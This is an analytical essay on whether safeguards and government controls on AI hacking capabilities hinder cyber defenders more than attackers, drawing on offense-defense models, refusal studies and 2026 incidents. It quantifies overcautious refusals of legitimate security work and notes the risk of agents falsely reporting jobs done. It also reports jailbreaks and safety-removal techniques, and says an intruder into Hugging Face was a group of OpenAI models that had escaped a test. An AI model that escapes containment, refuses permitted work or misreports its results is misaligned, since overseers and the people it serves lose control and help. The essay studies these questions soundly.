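Knowing about an attack helps defenders only if a fix exists and people adopt it. Shevlane and Dafoe think software usually meets both conditions. Programmers can often write a patch that removes the flaw within weeks, and many programs update themselves. Attackers might well find the same flaw even without disclosure. Disclosure therefore tends to help defenders more than attackers once the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch.

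Software is also the area where defenders most clearly need attackers' capabilities, because they have to find a flaw before they can fix it. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues for AI agents that find and confirm flaws as an attacker would, so that defenders can use the results to write patches and tests. But it recommends releasing offensive capabilities in stages and keeping such agents in audited, controlled environments.

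A fix for a physical lock spreads much more slowly. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world.

For some pathogens, defenders may have no fix to distribute. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, for which nobody had developed a vaccine. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) similarly argues that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design. In that case, giving defenders the better model would not be enough.

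Sometimes defenders don't need the attackers' knowledge. As Shevlane and Dafoe point out, plans for a centrifuge that enriches uranium don't help anyone build a better bunker. Some biological knowledge may be similar, since a hospital can stockpile masks without knowing how to make a virus spread faster. But the people designing a vaccine against that virus might need that knowledge.

Trust is also difficult to repair because people recognise each other by voice, and no software update can remove that habit. Most people wouldn't want to lose it. Criminals once exploited it by using artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. Software that detects artificial voices might have to monitor private calls, and would sometimes raise false alarms. Attackers can also use a detector to select the fakes it misses. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) calls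 humans the weakest link in security, and cites research in which fully automated phishing (sending deceptive messages to steal information) worked as well as messages written by human experts.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes society less secure in a significant fraction of cases. Their reasoning fits fake voices and fake news better than it fits the models at issue in 2026, whose most alarming skill is finding flaws in software. If patches spread quickly, Shevlane and Dafoe's account of software gives some support to the objection that restricting these models impedes defence.

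### What happens as both sides improve

AI may make attackers and defenders better at finding flaws at the same time. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, studied how this affects zero-days, which are flaws that attackers know about and the software's makers don't. In a simple version of their model, a system has N flaws. Attackers find x of them and defenders find y, at random and independently, and defenders fix everything they find. The number of zero-days that attackers can expect to have is then:

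x × (N − y) / N

When attackers and defenders get equally better at finding flaws, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit later. Suppose there are ten flaws. If each side finds two, attackers can expect 1.6 zero-days, because defenders have probably missed most of what attackers found. If each side finds five, the number rises to 2.5. If each finds eight, it falls back to 1.6, and if each finds all ten, it falls to zero.

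A restriction that holds both sides back equally could therefore do good or harm. If it keeps both sides at finding five flaws when they would otherwise have found eight, attackers are left with 2.5 zero-days instead of 1.6. If it keeps both at two when they would otherwise have found five, attackers are left with 1.6 instead of 2.5. A restriction that holds one side back more than the other makes a bigger difference. Attackers can expect four zero-days if they find eight flaws and defenders find five, but only one if those numbers are reversed.

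The model assumes that no new flaws appear. If AI also helps people write code faster, and that code contains new flaws, defenders may never find nearly all the flaws. But if both sides use similar tools, they may tend to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show would favour defenders.

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern wherever defenders can stop an attack at any point they fully cover and can cover every point with enough investment, but attackers can exploit the gaps until then. Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions, because a ship can't surround itself with a wall of interceptors, so more missiles on both sides would favour the attacker. They left pathogens and phishing for later work, so it would be a mistake to assume that better AI for everyone must eventually favour defence in those fields too. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) note in *Considerations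 Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that one AI system can favour attack in one field and defence in another.

### Weighing misuse against legitimate use

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, ask when it is right to limit a capability, given that nearly every limit also hinders legitimate use. They divide misuse into stages: someone acquires a capability and misuses it, the misuse causes harm, and society responds, for instance by prosecuting. They generally prefer to intervene after the first stage, when people know more about the situation than a developer can tell from a dual-use request.

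They think restrictions on capabilities are more justified when later measures don't work well enough, when the potential harm is large, and when the restriction can target misuse rather than legitimate use. They combine the last two considerations by multiplying two ratios. The first is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The second is the proportion of that harm the restriction prevents divided by the proportion of that value it destroys. The product is the harm prevented per unit of value lost, so a restriction does more good than harm if the product is above 1.

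Suppose a classifier prevents 10 per cent of the harm from misuse and destroys 40 per cent of the value of legitimate use. If misuse does twice as much harm as legitimate use does good, the harm prevented is half the value lost, and the classifier isn't worth having. If misuse does ten times as much harm, the harm prevented is 2.5 times the value lost, and the classifier is worth having even though it hinders legitimate users proportionately more than attackers.

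A large enough threat seems to justify many badly aimed restrictions, but this argument is weaker when the legitimate use is defence. Defensive work is valuable because it prevents harm, so losing it matters more when the threat is more dangerous. The size of the threat is therefore a much better argument for restricting a capability when defenders can do little with it than when they can use it to remove the danger.

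Anderljung and Hazell's example of toxins is a case of the first sort. In 2021, two researchers altered a drug-discovery program that normally penalised toxic molecules so that it rewarded them instead. In a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, it listed more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell suggest offering such programs only as online services that filter out highly toxic results, with an approval process for researchers who need those results to develop countermeasures. They accept that a determined person could build an unfiltered version, since the two researchers used public data and software, but think reducing the number of people who can is still worthwhile. They also think screening orders at chemical synthesis companies probably matters more.

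They are less keen on preventing phishing by limiting what models can write. A phishing email can look just like a marketing email, so a filter strict enough to block phishing would often block marketing emails too. They think it may be more effective to check incoming messages for signs of fraud, whether or not AI wrote them.

### A simple timing model

Many of these considerations affect when each side is ready. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate. Attackers get a capability in month A and defenders get it in month F. Defenders then need D months to put the countermeasure in place. The exposure window, during which only the attackers are ready, lasts E months:

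E = max(0, F + D − A)

If defenders finish before attackers get the capability, the window of exposure is zero. Suppose defenders get a new model at once (F = 0) and take nine months to find the flaws it can detect, repair them and distribute the fixes (D = 9). If attackers get the capability in month 6 (A = 6), the window is three months. The six months before attackers get the capability are roughly what the policy researcher Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer.

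Suppose that a restriction delays attackers by *a* months, defenders' access by *f* months and the deployment of the countermeasure by *d* months. If the window was already open, the restriction lengthens it only if *f* + *d* is greater than *a*. A restriction can therefore delay defenders without leaving them more exposed.

| Restriction | Countermeasure ready | Attackers ready | Exposure window |
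|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 9 | Month 6 | 3 months |
| Refusals (*f* = 2, *a* = 0.5) | Month 11 | Month 6.5 | 4.5 months |
| Staged release (*f* = 0, *a* = 4) | Month 9 | Month 10 | None |
| Six-month pause for everyone | Month 15 | Month 12 | 3 months |
| Six-month pause with preparation (D = 7) | Month 13 | Month 12 | 1 month |

The refusals delay defenders by two months, perhaps because they have to apply for special access or find another tool. Attackers lose only two weeks because they soon find a jailbreak. If the jailbreak took them three months, the window would shrink to two months, and the same refusals would make society safer. Researchers can measure how often a model refuses security work, but that rate doesn't show how long the refusals delay defenders or attackers.

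The staged release works because approved defenders start immediately while attackers wait. If another developer published an equivalent model in month 6, the restriction would not delay attackers, and the window would be three months, the same as without it.

A six-month pause that binds everyone delays attackers and defenders equally, so it doesn't by itself change the window between them. It helps only if defenders use the time to shorten their later work, for example by listing the software they run or automating their updates. It could also leave defenders much worse off if a foreign developer ignored it. If attackers were delayed by only two months while defenders were still delayed by six, the window would grow by four months, to seven.

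The speed of the countermeasure can matter more than any of these restrictions. If defenders needed four months instead of nine, the window would be closed in every row of the table. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) gives some support for this. In its simulation of attacks that need very few resources, the best plan was to put all extra investment into responding faster rather than finding more flaws. The expected time under compromise was then 0.30 of the model's time units, compared with 0.79 for a defender who could improve only at finding flaws.

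But speeding up one step may just move the delay to another. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) gives a numerical example in which AI speeds up both attacks and patching, and defenders then can't find flaws fast enough to stop the number of exploits from growing without limit.

### Giving defenders a head start

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the choice between these release policies in much more detail. The defender has to find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the patch. The developer decides when each side gets a new AI model.

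When both sides switched from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to Anthropic's much stronger Claude Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while defenders' losses barely changed. AI helped both sides, but defenders had more steps to complete, and AI did not make users install patches sooner. When defenders had Mythos Preview and attackers had only its predecessor, attack frequency fell to 0.26 and defenders' losses fell by more than a quarter. Withholding the new model from both sides gave defenders no such advantage. The best head start was 12 weeks with one flaw to fix and 24 weeks with two.

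These durations are rough because five simulated experts, all running on the same AI model, supplied the success rates for each step. More importantly, attackers in the model can't get an equivalent capability from another developer, so a 24-week head start delays them by the full 24 weeks, which is what critics of restrictions doubt.

The attackers' advantage may also be smaller than Landolt and colleagues assume. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that AI attackers and defenders performed almost equally well in live contests where the defenders also had to keep their systems running. But contests don't reproduce patching delays in places like hospitals, and the study recommends adding such delays to future tests.

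In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large American organisations a head start by letting them use Mythos Preview for defensive work. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares them mainly with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's rules excluded. Relative to those firms, the organisations with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 per cent before the launch.

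That is encouraging, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. The share fell because many more flaws were disclosed and attackers did not exploit the additional ones. This counts against the fear that more disclosure gives attackers more to work with, but doesn't show that attacks became rarer. Mosk also had no data on whether users installed the patches, which can be the slowest part of D. The comparison is also imperfect because Anthropic chose who got access and Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules.

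### What the timing model omits

The timing model counts a month of exposure to website vandalism the same as a month of exposure to an engineered pandemic. It also treats attackers as a single group. A state might have the capability in month 0 and criminal gangs might get it in month 6, so a restriction could leave exposure to the state unchanged while greatly reducing the number of people able to attack.

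A restriction can also affect some defenders more than others. A small software supplier left out of the staged release, for example, gets the model four months later, when it becomes public. If attackers are also delayed by four months, the supplier is exposed for three months, the same as with no restriction. If attackers get an equivalent model elsewhere in month 6, the supplier is exposed for seven. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls the danger from denying defenders such capabilities an "offensive overhang". It suggests that developers who can admit only some defenders give priority to those whose work protects others, such as software suppliers and security providers.

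Access to a powerful model may not be enough for the weakest organisations, many of which lack the staff or expertise to use it. Bengio and colleagues note that defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools without standard ways to check their reliability, while attackers can use unreliable ones. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which studies organisations that lag behind in security, observes that there are already more flaws than attackers can exploit. For these organisations, an AI that helps attackers exploit more known flaws may be a bigger problem than one that finds new flaws.

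Finally, in the model, defenders can't start until they have the AI capability, but many countermeasures don't need it. A hospital can begin setting up offline backups today. If that takes nine months, the refusals in the table don't delay it, but they do delay attackers by half a month, which shortens the window from 3 months to 2.5. The same refusals lengthen the window to 4.5 months for a software company that needs the AI model to find flaws in its code.

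## Safeguards that block security work

The objection's second premise, that restrictions affect defenders, is almost certainly true of the safeguards on hosted models, because a classifier that can't identify the user will sometimes block a defender. It is harder to say how often this happens in security work and how much it hinders defenders, who may be able to rephrase the request, switch to another model or apply for special access.

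### Where to set the threshold

A classifier in effect estimates how likely a request is to be harmful, and blocks it if the estimate exceeds a threshold. If the developer lowers the threshold, the classifier misses fewer attackers but blocks more defenders. To reduce both kinds of error, the developer needs a better classifier.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives 100,000 requests about security, 100 of them from attackers. At a high threshold, the classifier catches 80 of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of the rest, or 1,998. At a lower threshold, it catches 95 and wrongly blocks 10 per cent, or 9,990. The lower threshold stops 15 more harmful requests but also blocks 7,992 more harmless ones, about 533 for each extra harmful request stopped. At either threshold, most of the blocked requests are harmless because so few requests come from attackers.

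Whether that price is worth paying depends on the size of the harms. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, H the harm done by answering a harmful one, and L the loss from blocking a harmless one. Blocking does more good than answering when *p* × H is greater than (1 − *p*) × L, which is the same as:

*p* > L / (H + L)

If H is 99 times L, the threshold is 1 per cent, and the developer should block a request that is 98 per cent likely to be harmless. So Anthropic is not being irrational when it deliberately blocks such requests as a safety margin.

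The formula also shows where a margin can go wrong. L is small for a student doing coursework and large for someone with an intruder in their network, but the classifier applies the same threshold to both. H should include only the help that an attacker couldn't easily get elsewhere. If a weaker, freely available model would give the same answer, H is close to zero and there is little reason to block it.

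For Fable 5, Anthropic widened the margin so far that a request about security had to look "very clearly safe" to get through. It accepted the extra false alarms so that it could offer the model's other abilities to the general public. Without such heavy filtering, many defenders might not have had access to Fable 5 at all. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a trick that gets slightly past the classifier only lets through requests that are probably harmless.

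Anthropic widened the blocked area again in late June, to stop the jailbreak that Amazon researchers had reported. The new classifier blocks this technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic says the technique had produced only routine defensive work. In one case Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. H was therefore very small, and on the formula alone the new classifier seems unjustified. Anthropic may have had another reason to introduce it, since the government had imposed its export controls because of this jailbreak and lifted them on the day Anthropic announced the fix.

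Companies have more incentive to prevent missed attacks than false alarms. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed that they were extremely strong. That is a judgement about missed attacks. Anthropic is also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The first criterion is sensible and would have given Amazon's technique a low score. But there is no matching scale for false alarms, so a company could follow this one perfectly and never learn how many defenders it was turning away.

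### Refusals in a student competition

The most detailed attempt to count those defenders is *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers. It uses requests that teams of American students typed while defending live computer systems against professional attackers in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. The data set contains 2,390 exchanges, each with one prompt and one answer, and covers three models from 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3.

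A program searched the answers for phrases such as "I'm unable to". It found 291 refusals, including polite deflections and deliberately vague advice as well as outright refusals.

| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 | 6.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
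| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| User states their authority | 21.8% |
| User does not | 11.6% |

The refusal rate was highest for system hardening, which means changing a computer's settings to make it more secure and is among the most defensive kinds of security work. Malware analysis, the study of hostile programs, came second. Prompts containing any of 11 attack-related words, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell", were refused 2.72 times as often as other prompts.

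Refusals depended on more than these words. Campbell and colleagues trained several programs to predict which prompts the models would refuse, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A program that used only the presence of attack words or a claim of authority scored 0.57, while one that used a numerical representation of the prompt's whole meaning scored 0.83. The models seem to have learned what harmful requests generally look like, and much defensive work looks similar, so a defender can't avoid refusals just by leaving out a few words.

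Surprisingly, students who claimed authority, by mentioning that they were on the blue team (the defending side) or in a sanctioned competition, were refused more often than students who didn't. Campbell and colleagues suggest that such claims may signal that the request is sensitive, or that models have learned to treat them as suspect because attackers often make them up. When the researchers had the claims removed from these prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent. In one example, a student wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, for a competition try-out, and Llama refused. When the prompt called the event a "challenge" and no longer mentioned training athletes, Llama explained how to do it.

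It can make sense for a model to discount a claim that anyone can type, and even to treat it as a warning sign if attackers make it more often than defenders do. None of these students were attackers, so the extra refusals only blocked legitimate requests, but a developer may see the claim mostly in jailbreak attempts.

### How far to trust the figures

Some of the study's more striking numbers come from very few prompts. Its percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained attack vocabulary and about 130 stated the user's authority. Campbell and colleagues report the highest refusal rate in the data, 50 per cent, for prompts that did both, but that figure must come from about ten prompts.

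The study describes the prompts with and without attack vocabulary as "semantically equivalent", but they were different prompts about different problems. A student who writes "payload" may also be asking for something riskier. Rewording the same prompt would separate the effect of the vocabulary from the effect of the request, but the study did this only for claims of authority and left the attack vocabulary in place. The default-password program was also an attack tool that somebody wanted for training, so not every request from a defence competition is plainly defensive.

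The labelling is also unreliable. Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and judged 35 per cent to be refusals, where the program had labelled 50 per cent that way. The labels matched on 80 per cent of the answers, so about 35 of the 100 answers the program labelled as refusals were not refusals, and it missed about five real ones. Its list of phrases for detecting refusals includes "could be used for", which also appears in helpful explanations.

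Campbell and colleagues' conclusion that their refusal rates are upper bounds doesn't quite follow. If the program made errors at the same rates across the whole data set, the refusals it missed would roughly cancel out the answers it wrongly counted as refusals, because it had many more answers in which to miss a refusal. The overall figure of 12.2 per cent could then be about right, but the rates for the tasks refused most often would be too high. The rate for system hardening would fall from 43.8 to about 31 per cent, which is still high.

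The zero for log analysis is probably misleading in the other direction. The program put each prompt into the first category it matched, and log analysis was last on the list, so a request about a log that mentioned malware or an incident counted as malware analysis or incident response.

The most important question for the objection is whether the refusals made the students worse at defending. Campbell and colleagues say in their methods that they calculated the correlation between each team's refusal rate and its competition score, but they don't report it in the results or the appendices. The study can't distinguish a student who rephrased a prompt and had an answer 20 seconds later, losing almost nothing, from one who gave up on securing a server and may have lost it. It therefore gives no estimate of how long refusals delay defenders, which the exposure window depends on.

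The study is also weak evidence of how often models refuse now. The 2024 models mostly wrote their own refusals, as developers had trained them to, whereas Fable 5 has separate classifiers with a deliberately wide margin. Professionals also write different prompts from students and have other tools to use when a model refuses. The study is good evidence that safeguards have blocked legitimate defensive work, most often when the work most resembled an attack, but its percentages shouldn't be applied to 2026.

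### Newer measurements

Two indexes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis measure quite different things in current models. The Cyber Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in September, tests whether a model can find and confirm software flaws, then repair them without breaking anything else. None of its tasks requires a working exploit. One of its three tests has 120 tasks in which the model audits and patches a real open-source project. Another has 131 tasks, each from a different C or C++ project, in which the model must find, reproduce and fix memory-handling errors.

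The Cyber Index reports safety blocks separately from successes. This is useful because a model that refuses to look for a flaw helps the defender no more than one that looks and misses it, but the developer could fix only the refusal by changing the safeguards. The index doesn't yet cover incident response, though Artificial Analysis plans to add it.

The Safety Index followed in December. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes it as a balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones on similar subjects, so a model that refused everything would score badly. This improves on tests that count every refusal as a success, and it is close to what a regulator would need to reward developers for telling attackers and defenders apart.

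But the index starts, by design, with harms that nearly everybody condemns and that have no legitimate use, which are the easy cases for a classifier. The hard cases in security are requests with both a legitimate use and a harmful one, so a model could do well on the Safety Index and still block an incident responder's logs. The index also gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones, so a developer that wanted a higher score would have some incentive to lower its threshold for refusing. That weighting may be right for harms with no legitimate use, but it would be harder to defend if a later version applied it to dual-use security work.

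### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 an intruder got into part of Hugging Face's systems through a malicious data set, stole credentials and moved between several of the company's computing clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to separate serious warnings from routine ones, detected the intrusion. The responders then had to work out from a log of more than 17,000 events in what order things had happened, which credentials the intruder had touched, and which actions were decoys.

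They first sent the log to frontier models through commercial services, but Hugging Face reported that the attack commands and exploit code in it triggered the providers' safeguards. The company's first disclosure did not name the models. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports, from a longer account the company published on 27 July, that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Anthropic normally passes a blocked Fable 5 request to Opus 4.8, but Hugging Face's experience suggests that switching to a weaker model with its own safeguards doesn't always help.

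The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. It finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company, which would have been a good reason to do so from the start. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to test it before they need it.

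This is the best-documented case of a safeguard hindering a defender during a real incident, and it clearly supports the second premise. It is weaker evidence of serious harm. The refusals affected the investigation of the attack, not its detection, and Hugging Face did not attribute any further damage to them in its disclosure. The company also said that the AI analysis had let it match the attacker's speed.

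The Hugging Face incident is also a poor guide to how the same safeguards affect criminals. Hugging Face did not know at first what was behind the intrusion, and observed that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" whichever model it was using. The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. An ordinary criminal gang would have had to find a jailbreak or run an open-weight model. Hugging Face found a suitable open-weight model within hours, though, so a competent gang probably could too.

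Hugging Face's view that this was no argument against safeguards on hosted models is consistent with its advice, because a company with a tested open-weight model ready can tolerate a strict classifier on Fable 5. That solution depends on developers continuing to publish capable open-weight models, so strict safeguards on hosted models would be much harder to combine with a ban on open ones.

### The "safety penalty"

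Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat-research arm, takes a harder line on the same incident. It uses the term "safety penalty" for the friction defenders face when safeguards meant for the general public interfere with legitimate security work. An analyst whose model won't unscramble a piece of malware has to do it by hand, and may not have time during an attack.

Talos argues that attackers face no such penalty. They can use an open-weight model with fewer restrictions, or remove the safety training, a technique known as abliteration. It also says that the penalty used to be worth accepting because frontier models were so far ahead, but open-weight models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning and the newest frontier models have stricter safeguards than earlier ones.

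The gap between Fable 5 and open-weight models doesn't by itself put defenders at a disadvantage, because it affects attackers too. If open-weight models are nearly as good, both sides lose little by using them, and the safety penalty comes mostly from having relied on a single supplier. If they are still well behind, defenders who can't use Fable 5 lose a lot, but so do attackers, which means the safeguards are doing some good.

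The remaining disadvantage is practical, and Talos is more convincing on this point. Attackers can download a model and start using it, while a hospital or bank needs hardware, staff who know how to run it, and probably the approval of several committees. Hugging Face could switch to an open-weight model immediately because hosting them is its business, but Talos points out that most organisations couldn't.

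It suggests four ways to prepare, each with a drawback:

- **Running a model in-house** removes outside safeguards completely, but buying the processors can take months and few security teams have the staff.
- **Renting computing capacity** for a model of one's own avoids most of that work. Dedicated capacity is often scarce, however, and shared services may bring back the same filters.
- **Automatic rerouting** keeps the frontier model for most tasks and passes whatever it refuses to a smaller, unrestricted model. The team then has two systems to maintain, and they may interpret the same prompt differently.
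- **A shared model** for a whole industry would spread the cost. Members would have to agree on the rules, and an attack on the whole industry would have them all using it at once.

Rerouting also addresses one of Campbell and colleagues' main worries, that an autonomous security agent, unlike a person, could not rephrase a refused request and might leave a system exposed while reporting that the job was done. A gateway that detects refusals and sends the requests elsewhere would catch at least the obvious cases. It would still miss vague answers, because they don't look like refusals.

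Talos exaggerates when it says that every refusal during a live incident multiplies the value of an AI assistant by zero, since Hugging Face had a working substitute within hours. It also says that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response, but not by how much. Its practical advice is better. It suggests that security teams should record how often their models refuse. If they also recorded how long each refusal delayed them, they would have the figure missing from Campbell and colleagues' study.

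### Trusted access for defenders

Under trusted access, a company checks users' claims of authority, which a classifier can't do. In the formula above, these checks lower *p*. Suppose an ambiguous request is 2 per cent likely to be harmful when it comes from an unvetted user. If vetting makes attackers a hundred times rarer among users, the same request is about 0.02 per cent likely to be harmful, and a developer with a threshold of 1 per cent can answer it.

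Anthropic has a scheme of this kind called the Cyber Verification Program, and OpenAI has one called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's scheme has several levels. Customers need no special approval to use its general models, with the standard safeguards, for reviewing and patching code and for general defensive work. In August 2026 OpenAI added two further levels. CyberScoop reports that the first, Daybreak Blue, has lower safeguards and that OpenAI recommends most defenders start there. It covers malware analysis and incident response, two of the tasks on which Campbell and colleagues found high refusal rates.

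Daybreak Blue doesn't cover working out whether a newly found flaw can be exploited, according to SiliconANGLE. Defenders often want to know this so they can decide which of several hundred flaws to repair first. For that they need Daybreak Red, which uses a version of GPT-5.6 that is made for security work and less likely to refuse dual-use requests. By the time it launched the two levels, OpenAI had also built a benchmark of how often models refuse advanced security tasks.

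Both individuals and organisations can apply for trusted access. OpenAI may ask an organisation for evidence of its identity and for details of its security expertise, its planned work and the account it will use. The company reviews each request and says approval is not automatic, so a team that applies only after finding an intruder can't count on getting access in time. Trusted access and a model of their own are both much more useful to defenders who arrange them in advance.

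Approval doesn't end refusals either. OpenAI promises "reduced refusals" at the Blue level, and only on some models. Astra, its best general model, keeps the standard safeguards even for verified defenders, so they have to choose between it and an older model with looser filters. This may be a reasonable precaution while OpenAI learns what Astra can do, but it means trusted access removes only part of the delay.

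The conditions of use exclude some defenders. Under OpenAI's rules in June, approved organisations were supposed to use their access for internal security work, and not build it into products for customers or let third parties use it. This is a sensible way to keep track of who is using the model, but it is awkward for small organisations that have no security team and buy protection from a firm that does. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* describes a later initiative that goes some way towards helping them. It gives priority to water and electricity systems, local governments, community banks, non-profit organisations and open-source software. They can get help from OpenAI or through participating security companies, including training, which many of them will need at least as much as the model.

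Any such scheme also has to deal with stolen accounts. In October 2026 attackers broke into an older system at OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding agent. The breach affected 1.4 per cent of users of its online Console, where some customers keep the digital keys that connect them to AI services. Poireault (2026), in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, reported that it might have exposed keys for models from all three of those companies. Developers soon found unauthorised charges on their accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026). OpenCode linked the theft to distillation (training one model on the output of another), though sceptics saw no proof of this.

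OpenCode and Hugging Face both serve open-source developers, and both suffered break-ins within a few months. Unlike the Hugging Face case, OpenCode's announcement was about stolen keys and didn't involve a model refusing to help responders. The breach does suggest a risk in trusted access, which gives vetted defenders models with fewer safeguards. Vetting establishes who applied for an account, but a thief who has the key can use the account without being vetted. A key to such a model would be worth more to criminals than an ordinary one, so each defender a developer admits gives thieves another place to steal access. The theft is most likely at small organisations with weak security, which are also the ones that most need help.

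## Government controls on security tools and knowledge

A security team blocked by an overcautious classifier can complain to the developer, apply for trusted access or try a competitor's model. A government control is harder to get round, because it has the force of law and officials may take years to correct it. Government controls are therefore a good test of the objection's third premise, that restrictions hinder attackers less than defenders. Most of the evidence comes from the American export order of June 2026, the 1990s limits on exporting strong encryption, and the 2013 international rules on intrusion software.

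### The export order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times about the planned release of Fable 5 and met no objection. That Thursday, on a call with White House officials about another matter, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned that his researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

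On Friday 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. The export order arrived shortly after five that afternoon and required government approval before any foreign national could use either model. It applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, because American officials treat letting a foreigner use controlled technology inside the United States as an export. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so by ten that night it had taken both models offline for everyone.

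That Sunday, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. The letter had over 40 signatures by the evening of 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, and nearly 150 on 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*.

The letter's signatories included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and a former head of responsible AI at the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government. They wanted officials to base AI rules on scientific evidence, make them through a democratic process, and restrict no more than public safety required. They also asked for transparent enforcement with "appropriate time given to remediate" (quoted in Defense One, 2026).

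Talks in Washington ended without agreement on 16 June. Ten days later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the wider safety margin.

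### The government's reasons

The order did not explain the danger, and officials gave most of their reasons to reporters anonymously. One reason was that outsiders had got past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release. Anthropic had repeatedly said that models like Mythos were too good at hacking for public release, and it had relied on those safeguards when it released Fable 5, so officials had some reason to wonder what else people could get from the model. Amazon's warning was also hard to dismiss, since the company had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a scandal. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning. Bessent had been leading the response to Mythos largely because attacks using such models could threaten the financial system.

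An official complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic agrees that it knew, and wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had therefore tried to make jailbreaks narrow or very expensive, and to detect and shut down attacks that got through. The company also wrote that its own staff, the American and British governments and outside firms had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

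*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) also lists unauthorised Chinese access among the reported reasons for the order. The administration had approved 111 organisations, many of them abroad, to receive Mythos. Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off the company's access when the government asked. According to the Washington Post, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

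Another reason was that the government needed time to prepare. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration first, so that national security agencies could harden their own systems. The official did not consider other companies' models a threat because none had reached that level.

Finally, officials said Anthropic had failed to honour the early June executive order on AI and cybersecurity, and that they had spent hours on the Friday asking it to withdraw the model voluntarily. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort". flyingpenguin's *Amazon Told the White House to Kill Anthropic Fable Model* quotes this remark but does not accept it. Anthropic says it had the government's explicit approval to release Fable 5, and a source close to the company denied that it had refused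 to fix the problem.

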